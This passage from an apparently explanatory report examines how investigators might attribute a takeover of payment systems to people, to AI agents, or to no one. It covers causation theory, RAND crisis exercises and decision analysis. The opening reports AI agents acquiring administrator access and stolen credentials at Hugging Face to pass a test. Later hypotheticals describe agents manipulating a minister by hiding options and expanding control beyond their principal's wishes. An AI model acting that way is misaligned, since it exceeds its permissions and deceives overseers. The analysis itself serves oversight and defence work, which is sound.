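The agents gained a good deal of control for a few days, including administrator-level access to parts of both companies' systems. But they sought that access in order to pass a test, and there is no sign that they were trying to rule anything or to keep what they had gained. They also could not have kept it for long. Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI shut down the prototype, locked its files away and removed the package store from the test environment. People made all of these decisions, and they took effect, unlike parliament's vote to suspend the payment agents in the invented case. The incidents reported from California's complaint don't come close to a takeover either, since none of them involved a lasting loss of anyone's power to decide.

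## Can one takeover fit more than one explanation?

A takeover can fit more than one explanation at the same time. In the Hugging Face attack, people set the goal of passing a test and AI agents devised the attack. The explanation can also change during a takeover, as control of its goal and plan shifts. In the invented case, 18 months is long enough for a leader to lose control of his agents, or for a faction to take over a trend that nobody started. Investigators then have to find out when the change happened as well as who was in charge at the end.

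### A leader steered by his own systems

Suppose that in month 1 a minister orders the payment agents to make his government impossible to remove. The agents also write his briefings. By month 12 he approves almost everything they recommend and believes he is in command, but they show him only the options that serve a goal of their own. This takeover started as human-directed and became AI-directed.

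The agents might instead have no such goal and have only learned that he approves cheerful briefings. In that case, the minister has stopped directing the takeover, and nothing else directs its later stages.

His approval record could help date the change. If he rejected 30% of the agents' recommendations in the first six months and 2% afterwards, something changed around month six. But the agents may just have learned his tastes. To check, investigators could have people brief him again on 50 of the later decisions, using the original files, and ask him to choose again. If he reversed 20 of them, and most of those had given the agents more power, the date of the earliest one would suggest when the steering began. A minister facing trial has a strong reason to say he was deceived, though, so the agents' old drafts would be better evidence. They might show when the agents first worked out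 an option he would have liked and left it out of his briefing.

### A loyal system without its principal

Now suppose a bank executive has secretly made the payment agents loyal to him, and he dies in month eight. If he had left them one fixed order, the goal would still be his, but these agents serve whatever he wants, and he can no longer form new wishes. In month 14 they take over freight because they calculate that he would have liked it. The contracts he asked for are still part of a human plan, but the freight takeover comes from the agents' guess about what he would have wanted. As the agents make more decisions this way, the takeover gradually becomes AI-directed, even though they never turn against him.

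The agents could also misread him while he is alive. Perhaps he only wanted them to favour his companies, and they concluded that the surest way was to control payments in three countries. In that case, the plan to take control was AI-directed from the start, even though the agents were trying to please him. If he finds out in month nine and lets them continue, it becomes his plan too.

To work out when these changes happened, investigators would look for the last wish the executive expressed and check which later decisions follow from it. They could also run copies of the agents in a simulation where he is alive and tells them to give up freight. Copies that obey are probably still trying to serve him, while copies that refuse may have made control a goal of their own. In the misreading case, the best evidence is whether he tried to correct the agents after learning of the expansion or,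 for instance, bought shares in the ports they were about to capture.

### A trend that someone exploits

In another version, banks automate for nine months just to cut costs. Then a faction at the software supplier realises that soon nobody will be able to run payments by hand. The faction buys and closes the only company that trains manual operators. The takeover is undirected until month nine and human-directed afterwards, if the faction's efforts made a difference. An AI system seeking influence could exploit the same trend, which would make the later stage AI-directed.

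Investigators could date the faction's intention from the first memo that treats irreversible control as an aim. The memo wouldn't show whether the faction had any effect, so they could also look at the pace of change. If banks went from closing one manual fallback a month to closing four, the faction may have sped up the closures. A new wage agreement in month nine could also have sped them up, so investigators should compare countries where the faction operated with countries where it didn't. If the pace never changed anywhere, the faction probably benefited from a takeover that it didn't direct.

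### Followers without orders

A movement can also pursue a goal without anyone giving orders. Louis Beam, an American white supremacist, promoted this idea as "leaderless resistance" in an essay he published in 1983 and again in 1992. He argued that small cells with no headquarters could act for the same cause because their members shared an outlook and followed the same public news. He credited the idea to Ulius Amoss, a former US intelligence officer who had proposed it for resisting a communist government. The Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement, similarly let anyone who followed its published guidelines commit sabotage in its name.

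Suppose someone publishes an essay arguing that payment systems should be out of parliaments' reach. Employees at a few banks act on it, and so do AI agents at other banks after reading it. At first they share a goal but haven't divided the work, so they have no common plan and the takeover is undirected. The label is awkward because everyone involved wants the outcome.

The label changes once the followers adjust to one another. For example, a cell that reads that others have captured the northern ports might turn to the railways. The takeover is then human-directed if people make these plans and AI-directed if AI agents do. But if the essay set out who should do what, the plan came from its author, who may never have met any of the followers.

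The essay can't explain anything that happened before it was published. To find out whether it influenced the agents, investigators could train two small models on the same data, one with the essay and one without, and compare their behaviour. To date the start of a common plan, they would look for the first time a cell changed its target soon after news of another cell's success.

### Why "the cause" can be ambiguous

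Investigators with a complete record of who did what may still disagree about what caused the takeover, for example, when several causes were each necessary. Chin recounts that one very large sell order, followed by selling from high-speed trading algorithms, triggered the flash crash of 2010. If neither would have been enough alone, calling either one *the* cause is misleading.

Courts often use the **but-for test**, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. The test works well for necessary causes. In the flash crash, both the order and the algorithms would count as causes.

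The test fails when several causes are each sufficient, which is known as overdetermination. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the example of an arsonist who drops a match in a forest just as lightning strikes, where either alone would start a fire. Removing only one of them would not have saved the forest, so according to the test, neither caused the fire. The same problem would occur in the invented case if a faction bribed one manager to shut the last manual clearing office and another manager, who knew nothing of the bribe, cut off the office's funding on the same day.

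The but-for test also fails when one cause produces an outcome that another would otherwise have produced, which philosophers call preemption. In an example from *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), an assassin poisons a drink that a backup would otherwise have poisoned. The victim would have died anyway, yet the assassin plainly caused the death. Similarly, AI agents might take control in month 18 when competition between banks would have led to the same loss of control by month 30. If the question is why people lost control at all, the test does not count the agents as a cause, because people would have lost control without them.

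Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, repaired the test by asking whether the outcome would depend on an event if some other circumstances were different. Without the lightning, the fire would have depended on the match, so the match is a cause. The lightning is also a cause by the same reasoning.

We have to limit which circumstances can be changed. Otherwise the backup assassin would count as a cause too, because the death would have depended on him if the first assassin had stayed at home. Halpern and Pearl therefore also require that the event would still produce the outcome when steps in between stay as they actually were. The backup never poured any poison, and if we keep that fact fixed, his readiness doesn't lead to the death, so he isn't a cause. Likewise, competition isn't the cause of the takeover in month 18 if the steps by which it would have removed people's control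 hadn't yet happened.

In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), Halpern proposed a stricter version in which one may hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. Under this version, the match and the lightning are each part of a single cause. This seems a natural way to describe the bribe and the funding cut. But the definition isn't settled. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) finds an anomaly in how the theory separates preemption from overdetermination, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists further revisions up to 2025.

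The answer also depends on what investigators put in their model. A model of the forest with no variable for campfires can't identify a campfire as the cause, and most models leave out oxygen because their makers take it for granted. Investigators who similarly take competition for granted will blame only people or AI systems. Halpern considers this dependence an advantage because people can then argue about which model describes the world better. He is probably right, but the dependence also means that two honest investigators could study the same records and name different causes.

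The but-for test is still useful for choosing a remedy. If competition would have led to the same result a year later, stopping the agents delays that result by only a year.

### Categories, dimensions or processes

There are at least three views on how to describe mixed cases.

The best argument for keeping the categories is that the remedies differ. If AI agents are directing the takeover, people may have to isolate them even if that interrupts payments. If a faction is directing it, arresting the faction might be enough, and if nobody is, arrests will change very little. Chin also matches remedies to types of risk, such as customer checks to address deliberate misuse and better monitoring of agents to address risks that come from AI.

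Investigators who have to choose one category for a mixed case will neglect part of the problem, but they can categorise each stage separately. In the exploited trend, that would mean new rules for the first nine months and arrests for what came later. This works less well for the minister, whose agents may have gained influence over him so gradually that any dividing line would be arbitrary.

**Describe a takeover on several dimensions.** Chin does this for six catastrophic risks, citing psychiatric diagnosis as a field where fixed categories proved too simple. Apart from entity and polarity, which cover who or what the risk comes from and how many agents are involved, there are five dimensions:

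- *Intent* is whether the harm is deliberate.
- *Competency* is whether the AI causes harm by succeeding at something or by failing.
- *Linearity* is whether causes follow one another in a simple chain or involve feedback and cascades.
- *Reach* is whether the harm spreads to outsiders.
- *Order* is whether the harm is a direct effect or a knock-on effect.

This makes it easier to see what stays the same when a takeover changes hands. When the faction steps in during month nine, the intent changes, but the many agents and the feedback between them remain, so measures that address those features would still be needed.

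Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective, and the labels can be too. For gradual loss of control, Chin lists the entity as "variable", which leaves open who or what is behind the takeover. Chin labels the order "variable" when discussing that risk but "first-order" in the summary table. One could reply that Chin is describing a class of risks, and that investigators of a particular takeover would have evidence to settle the label. They could also disagree about only one of the seven dimensions.

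Chin uses words rather than numbers, and numerical scores could easily be more ambiguous. A score of 0.6 for human direction might mean that people did most of the planning, or that investigators are 60% sure that people did all of it.

**One view is that researchers should study the process instead of the agent.** Versions of this view include Critch's agent-agnostic processes and Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which Chin draws on. In a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another, small failures can combine into a catastrophe even if every part seems to work as intended. Chin recommends a safety engineering method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines how the controls on a system could fail instead of looking only for a broken part. The best argument for this view is that all the mixed cases above depended on people no longer being able to run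 payments without the agents, whoever was in charge. Working fallbacks would have made each takeover much harder.

But nobody can put a process on trial, and an inquiry that never asked who planned the takeover would benefit any plotters. Plotters would also look for ways around any repair, which a market trend doesn't do. Defenders of the process view can reply that engineers already design bank vaults and passwords to withstand people who adapt. That is a good answer to the worry about repairs, but it doesn't help anyone decide whom to arrest. An inquiry would therefore still need to ask whether people or AI systems directed the takeover, at least stage by stage.

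### How podcast guests divide over misuse and autonomous AI

Public debate often treats human misuse and autonomous AI as rival explanations. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) studied this debate on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show whose guests include many AI researchers and technology executives. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third reconciled the results. A 2026 revision covers episodes up to number 493 and contains 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects.

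On existential risk, 87 conclusions were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The models compared 9,182 pairs of opposing conclusions and classified 7,526 as real contradictions. They then searched for the premises where each disagreement began. On average, about 40% of these premises were about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts and only 11% were about values. So the guests mostly disagreed about how AI would behave and what would happen, and evidence could in principle help settle those questions.

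The models also grouped similar arguments, and the researchers sorted the groups by hand under broader questions. The table shows the number of chains of reasoning, each a conclusion and its premises, under four of these questions.

| Question | Optimistic chains | Pessimistic chains |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly can decisive AI capability emerge? | 21 | 35 |
| Can people engineer motivation, alignment and control? | 29 | 35 |
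| Is the risk human misuse or autonomous AI? | 12 | 16 |
| Is advanced AI humanity's protector or its successor? | 20 | 16 |

In eight of the 12 optimistic chains on misuse, the argument is that the danger comes from people and not from autonomous AI. "Optimistic" is a slightly odd word for this. The roboticist Sergey Levine, for example, said that current risks have more to do with human misuse and unreliable systems than with AI being too capable. The models classed this as optimistic about existential risk but pessimistic about reliability.

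Fear of human power also appears in seven of the 16 pessimistic chains, which include the risk that a few states or organisations could use AI for authoritarian control. Truong and colleagues conclude that the two sides partly share a concern about people, but differ over whether misuse displaces the risk from autonomous systems or compounds it. The mixed cases above support the view that misuse can compound that risk, because a minister who gives agents power for his own ends also gives them a chance to pursue their own goals.

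The sorting affects these counts in two ways. The most common argument for an AI-directed catastrophe, that a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity, has 14 chains, but they are under the question about engineering. The question about misuse has only two answers, and neither is an undirected takeover. The argument closest to an undirected takeover, that AI makes people obsolete, has seven chains under the question about successors.

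The guests of one podcast aren't a representative sample of experts, and a guest can contribute several chains. The figures show which arguments prominent people made in public, but not how many experts believe them.

### Responsibility without direction

People can be responsible for a takeover that they didn't direct. International criminal law applies a similar principle to military commanders. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a commander can be criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his control, even if he never ordered them, if he knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

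Halpern describes a way to measure responsibility that he developed with Hana Chockler:

*degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (N + 1)*

Here *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one act. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote was decisive, so *N* is 0 and each supporter has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so *N* is 5 and each has a responsibility of 1/6.

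Suppose the countries in the invented case could have kept control if at least four of ten banks had kept their manual fallbacks, but all ten dropped them. Three other banks would have had to keep theirs before any one bank's choice mattered, so each bank's degree of responsibility is one quarter. The ten degrees add up to 2.5, so they aren't shares of a fixed total.

With thousands of banks, the formula could make each bank's responsibility tiny, which seems too low for banks that all knew the danger. But responsibility stays high for anyone who could have changed the outcome alone. If a regulator had the power to make every bank keep its fallback and didn't use it, the regulator's responsibility is 1, even if nobody planned the takeover.

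Blame is different because it depends on what people knew or should have known. In Halpern's example, a firing squad has ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets is fully responsible for the death and the other nine aren't responsible at all, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of one in ten. Similarly, ten suppliers might release agents with the same untested permissions, and all ten would be equally careless even if only one product made a takeover possible.

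The same calculation applies to the regulator. If it had reason to think its inaction had a 20% chance of being decisive, its degree of blame is 0.2. If the warnings it received should have led it to put that chance at 60%, its degree of blame is 0.6, even if nobody there read them.

The minister whose agents came to steer him is also responsible on this measure, assuming the takeover would have failed if he hadn't let them write his briefings. To escape blame, he would have to show both that the agents had taken charge by month 12 and that a reasonable person in his position couldn't have seen it coming. The second would be difficult to show because he had ordered them to make his government impossible to remove.

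## How should leaders weigh the evidence and act before they are sure?

A government that suspects a takeover may have to act before investigators agree on who started it. Some of the best evidence on how officials handle this comes from crisis exercises that RAND, a US research organisation, has held since 2025.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of one scenario, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on national security. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

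In the first half, the players learned that a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and that 26 people had died in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody told the players who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take control of factories. They didn't communicate with anyone, and nobody knew their goals.

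The four runs had 50 places in all. Current or former senior US officials filled seven, current or former government staff filled ten, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the other 33. The fourth run consisted entirely of current and former officials, while the third had only one among its 12 players.

In every run the players debated who had launched the attack, because their advice depended on the answer. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response to deter Beijing from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

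The players saw these options as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for close cooperation on network defence. But the options conflicted mainly over how to treat China. The responses to terrorists and to a rogue AI agent both needed Chinese help, so confusing those two would probably have done less damage than misjudging China's role. Even partial attribution can therefore be useful. Ruling China in or out would have settled much of the argument, even if the players still didn't know who else to blame.

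Players in all four runs also wanted a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI agent. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered the attack would also use the channel to deny it. To be believed, an innocent government might have to hand over logs or let foreign experts examine the agents, and it might refuse because that would reveal how its best systems work.

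### What the exercises leave out

The exercise had only four runs. Notetakers recorded the discussions, and RAND analysts then picked out the issues on which decisions seemed to depend. We know what the players asked for, but not how many of them blamed China or how sure they were. Every run also revealed the same culprit, so the exercise can't show how often officials would blame the wrong one.

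The players' named candidates also didn't include an undirected cause. They asked for a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack, which is close to this, but an accident, unlike an undirected takeover, can come from one faulty system. Even after the revelation in the second half that AI agents had carried out the attack, it was still unclear whether the agents shared a plan.

A cyberattack that kills 26 people is also obviously a crisis, but a diffuse takeover may never look like one. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the exercises, criminals used a fictional government-backed AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. The players had no agreed threshold for calling this a national crisis, so they spent time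 debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. A parliament in the invented case could have set such a threshold in month one, for instance by deciding that a bank's failure to run payments by hand for two days would count as an emergency, whoever or whatever had caused it.

Attribution was less prominent in a larger set of RAND exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) summarises ten runs with 119 participants. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Attribution is not among the key issues in the summary, perhaps because the scenario already attributes the pandemic to an accident. The players did have to judge whether to restrict AI models or focus on particular threat actors, and only the second requires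 knowing who they are. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help regardless of who had released a virus.

### A worked example

When the evidence is mixed, leaders can use Bayes' rule to work out how far each finding should change their minds. Suppose a government in the invented case suspects that a foreign state is behind the payment, freight and dispatch agents. The figures in this example are also invented.

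Before looking at the evidence, the government puts the chance that the takeover is AI-directed at 20%, human-directed at 50% and undirected at 30%. Its regulator then blocks the payment agents from approving new suppliers, and the freight and dispatch agents respond with matching moves, as agents with a common plan might. Investigators also look for a person or group that gained far more than anyone else, and find none.

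To update the probabilities, the government multiplies each starting probability by the likelihood of each finding under that explanation. It then scales the three products so that they add up to 100%.

| | AI-directed | Human-directed | Undirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Likelihood of matching responses | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood of finding no beneficiary | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
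| Product | 0.084 | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| Updated probability | 50% | 36% | 14% |

The matching responses are strong evidence against an undirected takeover, but they don't help distinguish AI systems from people, because both would produce them equally often. Only the missing beneficiary helps with that. It is 3.5 times as likely if AI systems directed the takeover as if people did, which is enough to outweigh the government's initial suspicion of people.

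But the figure of 0.2 assumes that investigators usually find the people who gain. If the conspirators hide well enough that investigators would miss them half the time, the figure rises to 0.5, and the updated probabilities are 33% for AI-directed, 58% for human-directed and 9% for undirected. The leading explanation changes from AI-directed to human-directed, even though the government has learned nothing new about the takeover.

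### From probabilities to a decision

Leaders can't decide what to do from the most likely explanation alone, because some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose the government must either cooperate with the suspected state or confront it, and that if people planned the takeover, that state did. The government's advisers estimate how much harm would follow from each choice, with higher numbers meaning more harm.

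| | AI-directed | Human-directed | Undirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with the suspected state | 10 | 80 | 30 |
| Confront the suspected state | 100 | 20 | 70 |

The expected loss from each choice is the average of its three losses, weighted by their probabilities. If conspirators are easy to find, cooperation has an expected loss of about 38 and confrontation about 67, so the government should cooperate. If conspirators hide well, cooperation has an expected loss of about 53 and confrontation about 51, so confronting the suspected state is slightly better. Confrontation becomes the better choice once investigators would miss the conspirators more than about 47% of the time. Nobody could estimate that rate precisely, because it depends on how many conspiracies went undetected.

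Multiplying the two likelihoods assumes that, under each explanation, neither finding makes the other more or less likely. But conspirators who can hide their gains could probably also stop their agents from responding in an obvious pattern. If skilled conspirators would produce matching responses only 30% of the time instead of 60%, the chance of a human-directed takeover falls to 41% and cooperation is clearly better again. An adviser who argues that the conspirators are very clever should therefore apply that assumption to all the evidence, not only the finding it explains away.

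Some assumptions change the leading explanation without changing the best response. If the agents share a base model, they might respond alike without any plan. Suppose conspirators are easy to find, but the likelihood of matching responses in an undirected takeover is 0.4 instead of 0.1. The probabilities then become 35% for AI-directed, 25% for human-directed and 40% for undirected. The leading explanation changes again, but cooperation still has a much lower expected loss, about 36 against 68. Advisers who disagree about the cause should check whether they also disagree about the response before they spend a week arguing about it.

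### When to wait for more evidence

Waiting is worthwhile if new evidence might change the decision and the expected benefit is greater than the harm from the delay. In the example, suppose the government could search the records of the company that trained the agents. If people directed the takeover, the search has an 80% chance of finding their instructions. If no one directed it, investigators still have a 10% chance of finding something that looks like instructions, either because someone planted it or because the investigators misread an innocent file.

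If conspirators hide well, the government would confront the suspected state after a positive result and cooperate after a negative one. Searching first therefore reduces its expected loss by 23, from about 51 to 28. If every day of delay adds 2 to the expected loss, a one-week search is still worth doing because the delay adds only 14, but a two-week delay would add 28, which is more than the search saves. If conspirators are easy to find, the government is already fairly confident that it should cooperate, so the same search reduces the expected loss by only 12. Even a one-week search would then do more harm than good.

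Evidence that can't change the decision isn't worth waiting for. If investigators had already ruled out people, learning whether the takeover was AI-directed or undirected wouldn't change this choice, since cooperation has the lower loss either way. It would still matter for later decisions, such as whether to isolate the agents or change the rules for competition between banks.

In RAND's exercise, the main risk of waiting was another attack. Players in all four runs wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and their uncertainty pushed them towards more aggressive responses. Smith and colleagues report that players favoured preventive action even if it was disruptive. This is reasonable if the response would stop the next attack. But fear of another attack doesn't make it more likely that China launched the last one, and someone who wanted a war between the two countries could exploit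 that fear by staging a false-flag attack.

The harm from delay in a diffuse takeover would be easier to overlook. No single day of waiting would look dangerous, but every month more of the staff who could run payments by hand would find other jobs. The government could slow this down by freezing new contracts for the agents and paying the remaining staff to stay. It could also order companies to preserve their logs, so that nobody deletes the evidence it is waiting for. Unlike a confrontation with a foreign state, these steps are easy to undo if they turn out to be unnecessary.

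### How much proof governments need

Governments already have to decide how much proof they need before blaming another state for a cyberattack. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a report by Chinese and European lawyers, distinguishes technical attribution, which traces an operation's origin and methods, from political attribution, which is a public accusation. Neither by itself justifies countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take in response to another state's breach of international law. Countermeasures are allowed only if the breach is legally attributable to the state they target.

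Scholars generally distinguish four standards of proof:

- **Prima facie evidence** is enough to presume a fact unless somebody rebuts it.
- **Preponderance of evidence** means that the evidence for a claim outweighs the evidence against it.
- **Clear and convincing evidence** makes the claim highly probable.
- **Proof beyond reasonable doubt** leaves no room for any rational doubt.

No single standard of proof applies to all cyberattacks. According to Chen and colleagues, the prevailing view is that a more severe response requires stronger proof. One version of this view, from a Tallinn Paper summarised by the online publication ComplexDiscovery, would require a preponderance of evidence for countermeasures and clear and convincing evidence for self-defence. International courts tend to require clear and convincing evidence even for countermeasures, according to the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited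 cyber defence centre in Estonia.

The loss table shows why a sliding scale makes sense. Suppose the only possible culprits are the AI agents and the suspected state. Confronting the state if it is innocent raises the loss by 90 compared with cooperating, and cooperating if it is guilty raises the loss by 60 compared with confronting it. The government should confront the state only if the chance that it is guilty exceeds 90 ÷ (90 + 60), or 60%. If a mistaken confrontation could start a war and raise the loss by 900 instead of 90, the threshold rises to 94%.

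By these standards, the case against the suspected state in the example is weak. A 58% chance of a human plan might count as a preponderance of evidence, but it is hardly clear and convincing. The loss table also attributed every human plan to that state, although a company or a faction might be responsible. If there is a 70% chance that a human plan would be the state's, the chance that the state is behind the takeover is only 41%.

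Governments avoid such numbers. Germany asks for "a sufficient level of confidence" and the Czech Republic for "a sufficient degree of certainty", while Estonia wants reasonable rather than absolute certainty. Brazil adds that the difficulty of attribution doesn't justify a lower standard. These phrases leave governments a lot of freedom, but the CCDCOE notes that countermeasures against an innocent state are unlawful even if the government that took them had judged the evidence reasonably.

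None of the countries that have published a position accepts a legal duty to publish the evidence behind an accusation, though Russia has said that states shouldn't make public accusations without technical evidence. The report's Chinese authors warn that secrecy increases the risk of blaming the wrong state. They also think that, in principle, evidence a state obtains illegally, for example by breaking into foreign servers, shouldn't support an accusation. Their European colleagues think a state may rely on such evidence but is separately responsible for the break-in. This disagreement would matter a great deal in a cross-border takeover, because much of the evidence would be on computers in other countries.

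All these standards were written for accusations against states. They don't specify how sure a government should be before it concludes that AI agents directed a takeover, or that nobody in particular did. That gap may be less serious than it looks, because a government can suspend payment agents on its territory under its own laws without proving anyone guilty.

### What to do before the cause is known

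The players in RAND's exercise also looked for no-regret responses, which are measures worth taking whichever explanation is true. They suggested:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems;
- isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised;
- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

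Some of these steps would be harder to carry out than they sound. The players doubted that the US government could shut down large numbers of vulnerable systems, and they didn't know which ones were most at risk. A targeted shutdown would also need help from the companies that make and run the systems, some of which are abroad. Leaders might also regret isolating a data centre if it turned out to be uncompromised, since in the invented case this could stop wages from being paid.

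Few measures pass a strict test of no regret, and leaders who insisted on one would reject some very good precautions. Suppose rebuilding manual payments costs 5 on the scale of the loss table and reduces whatever loss remains by a quarter. If the takeover is AI-directed and the government cooperates with the suspected state, the loss is only 10, so the measure saves 2.5, less than it costs. But it saves more than 9 on average if conspirators are easy to find, and more than 12 if they hide well. A government should therefore rebuild manual payments under either assumption, even though it might later wish it hadn't.

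Jackson (2026) makes a broader case for such precautions in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He argues that countries which can withstand and recover from AI incidents may gain more from AI in the long run than countries that adopt it first, and that this resilience becomes more valuable as incidents become more severe and spread more easily. The risks he considers include deliberate misuse by people, AI systems that intentionally cause harm, and knock-on effects such as mass unemployment, which roughly match the three explanations of a takeover. His argument rests on hypothetical futures rather than measured results, but it supports paying for backups before anyone knows which danger they will be needed for.

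A precaution can be worth its cost to a country but not to the companies that have to pay for it. The ten banks in the earlier example had this problem with their manual fallbacks. A government that wanted working fallbacks in month 18 would have had to make them compulsory while they still looked like a waste of money.
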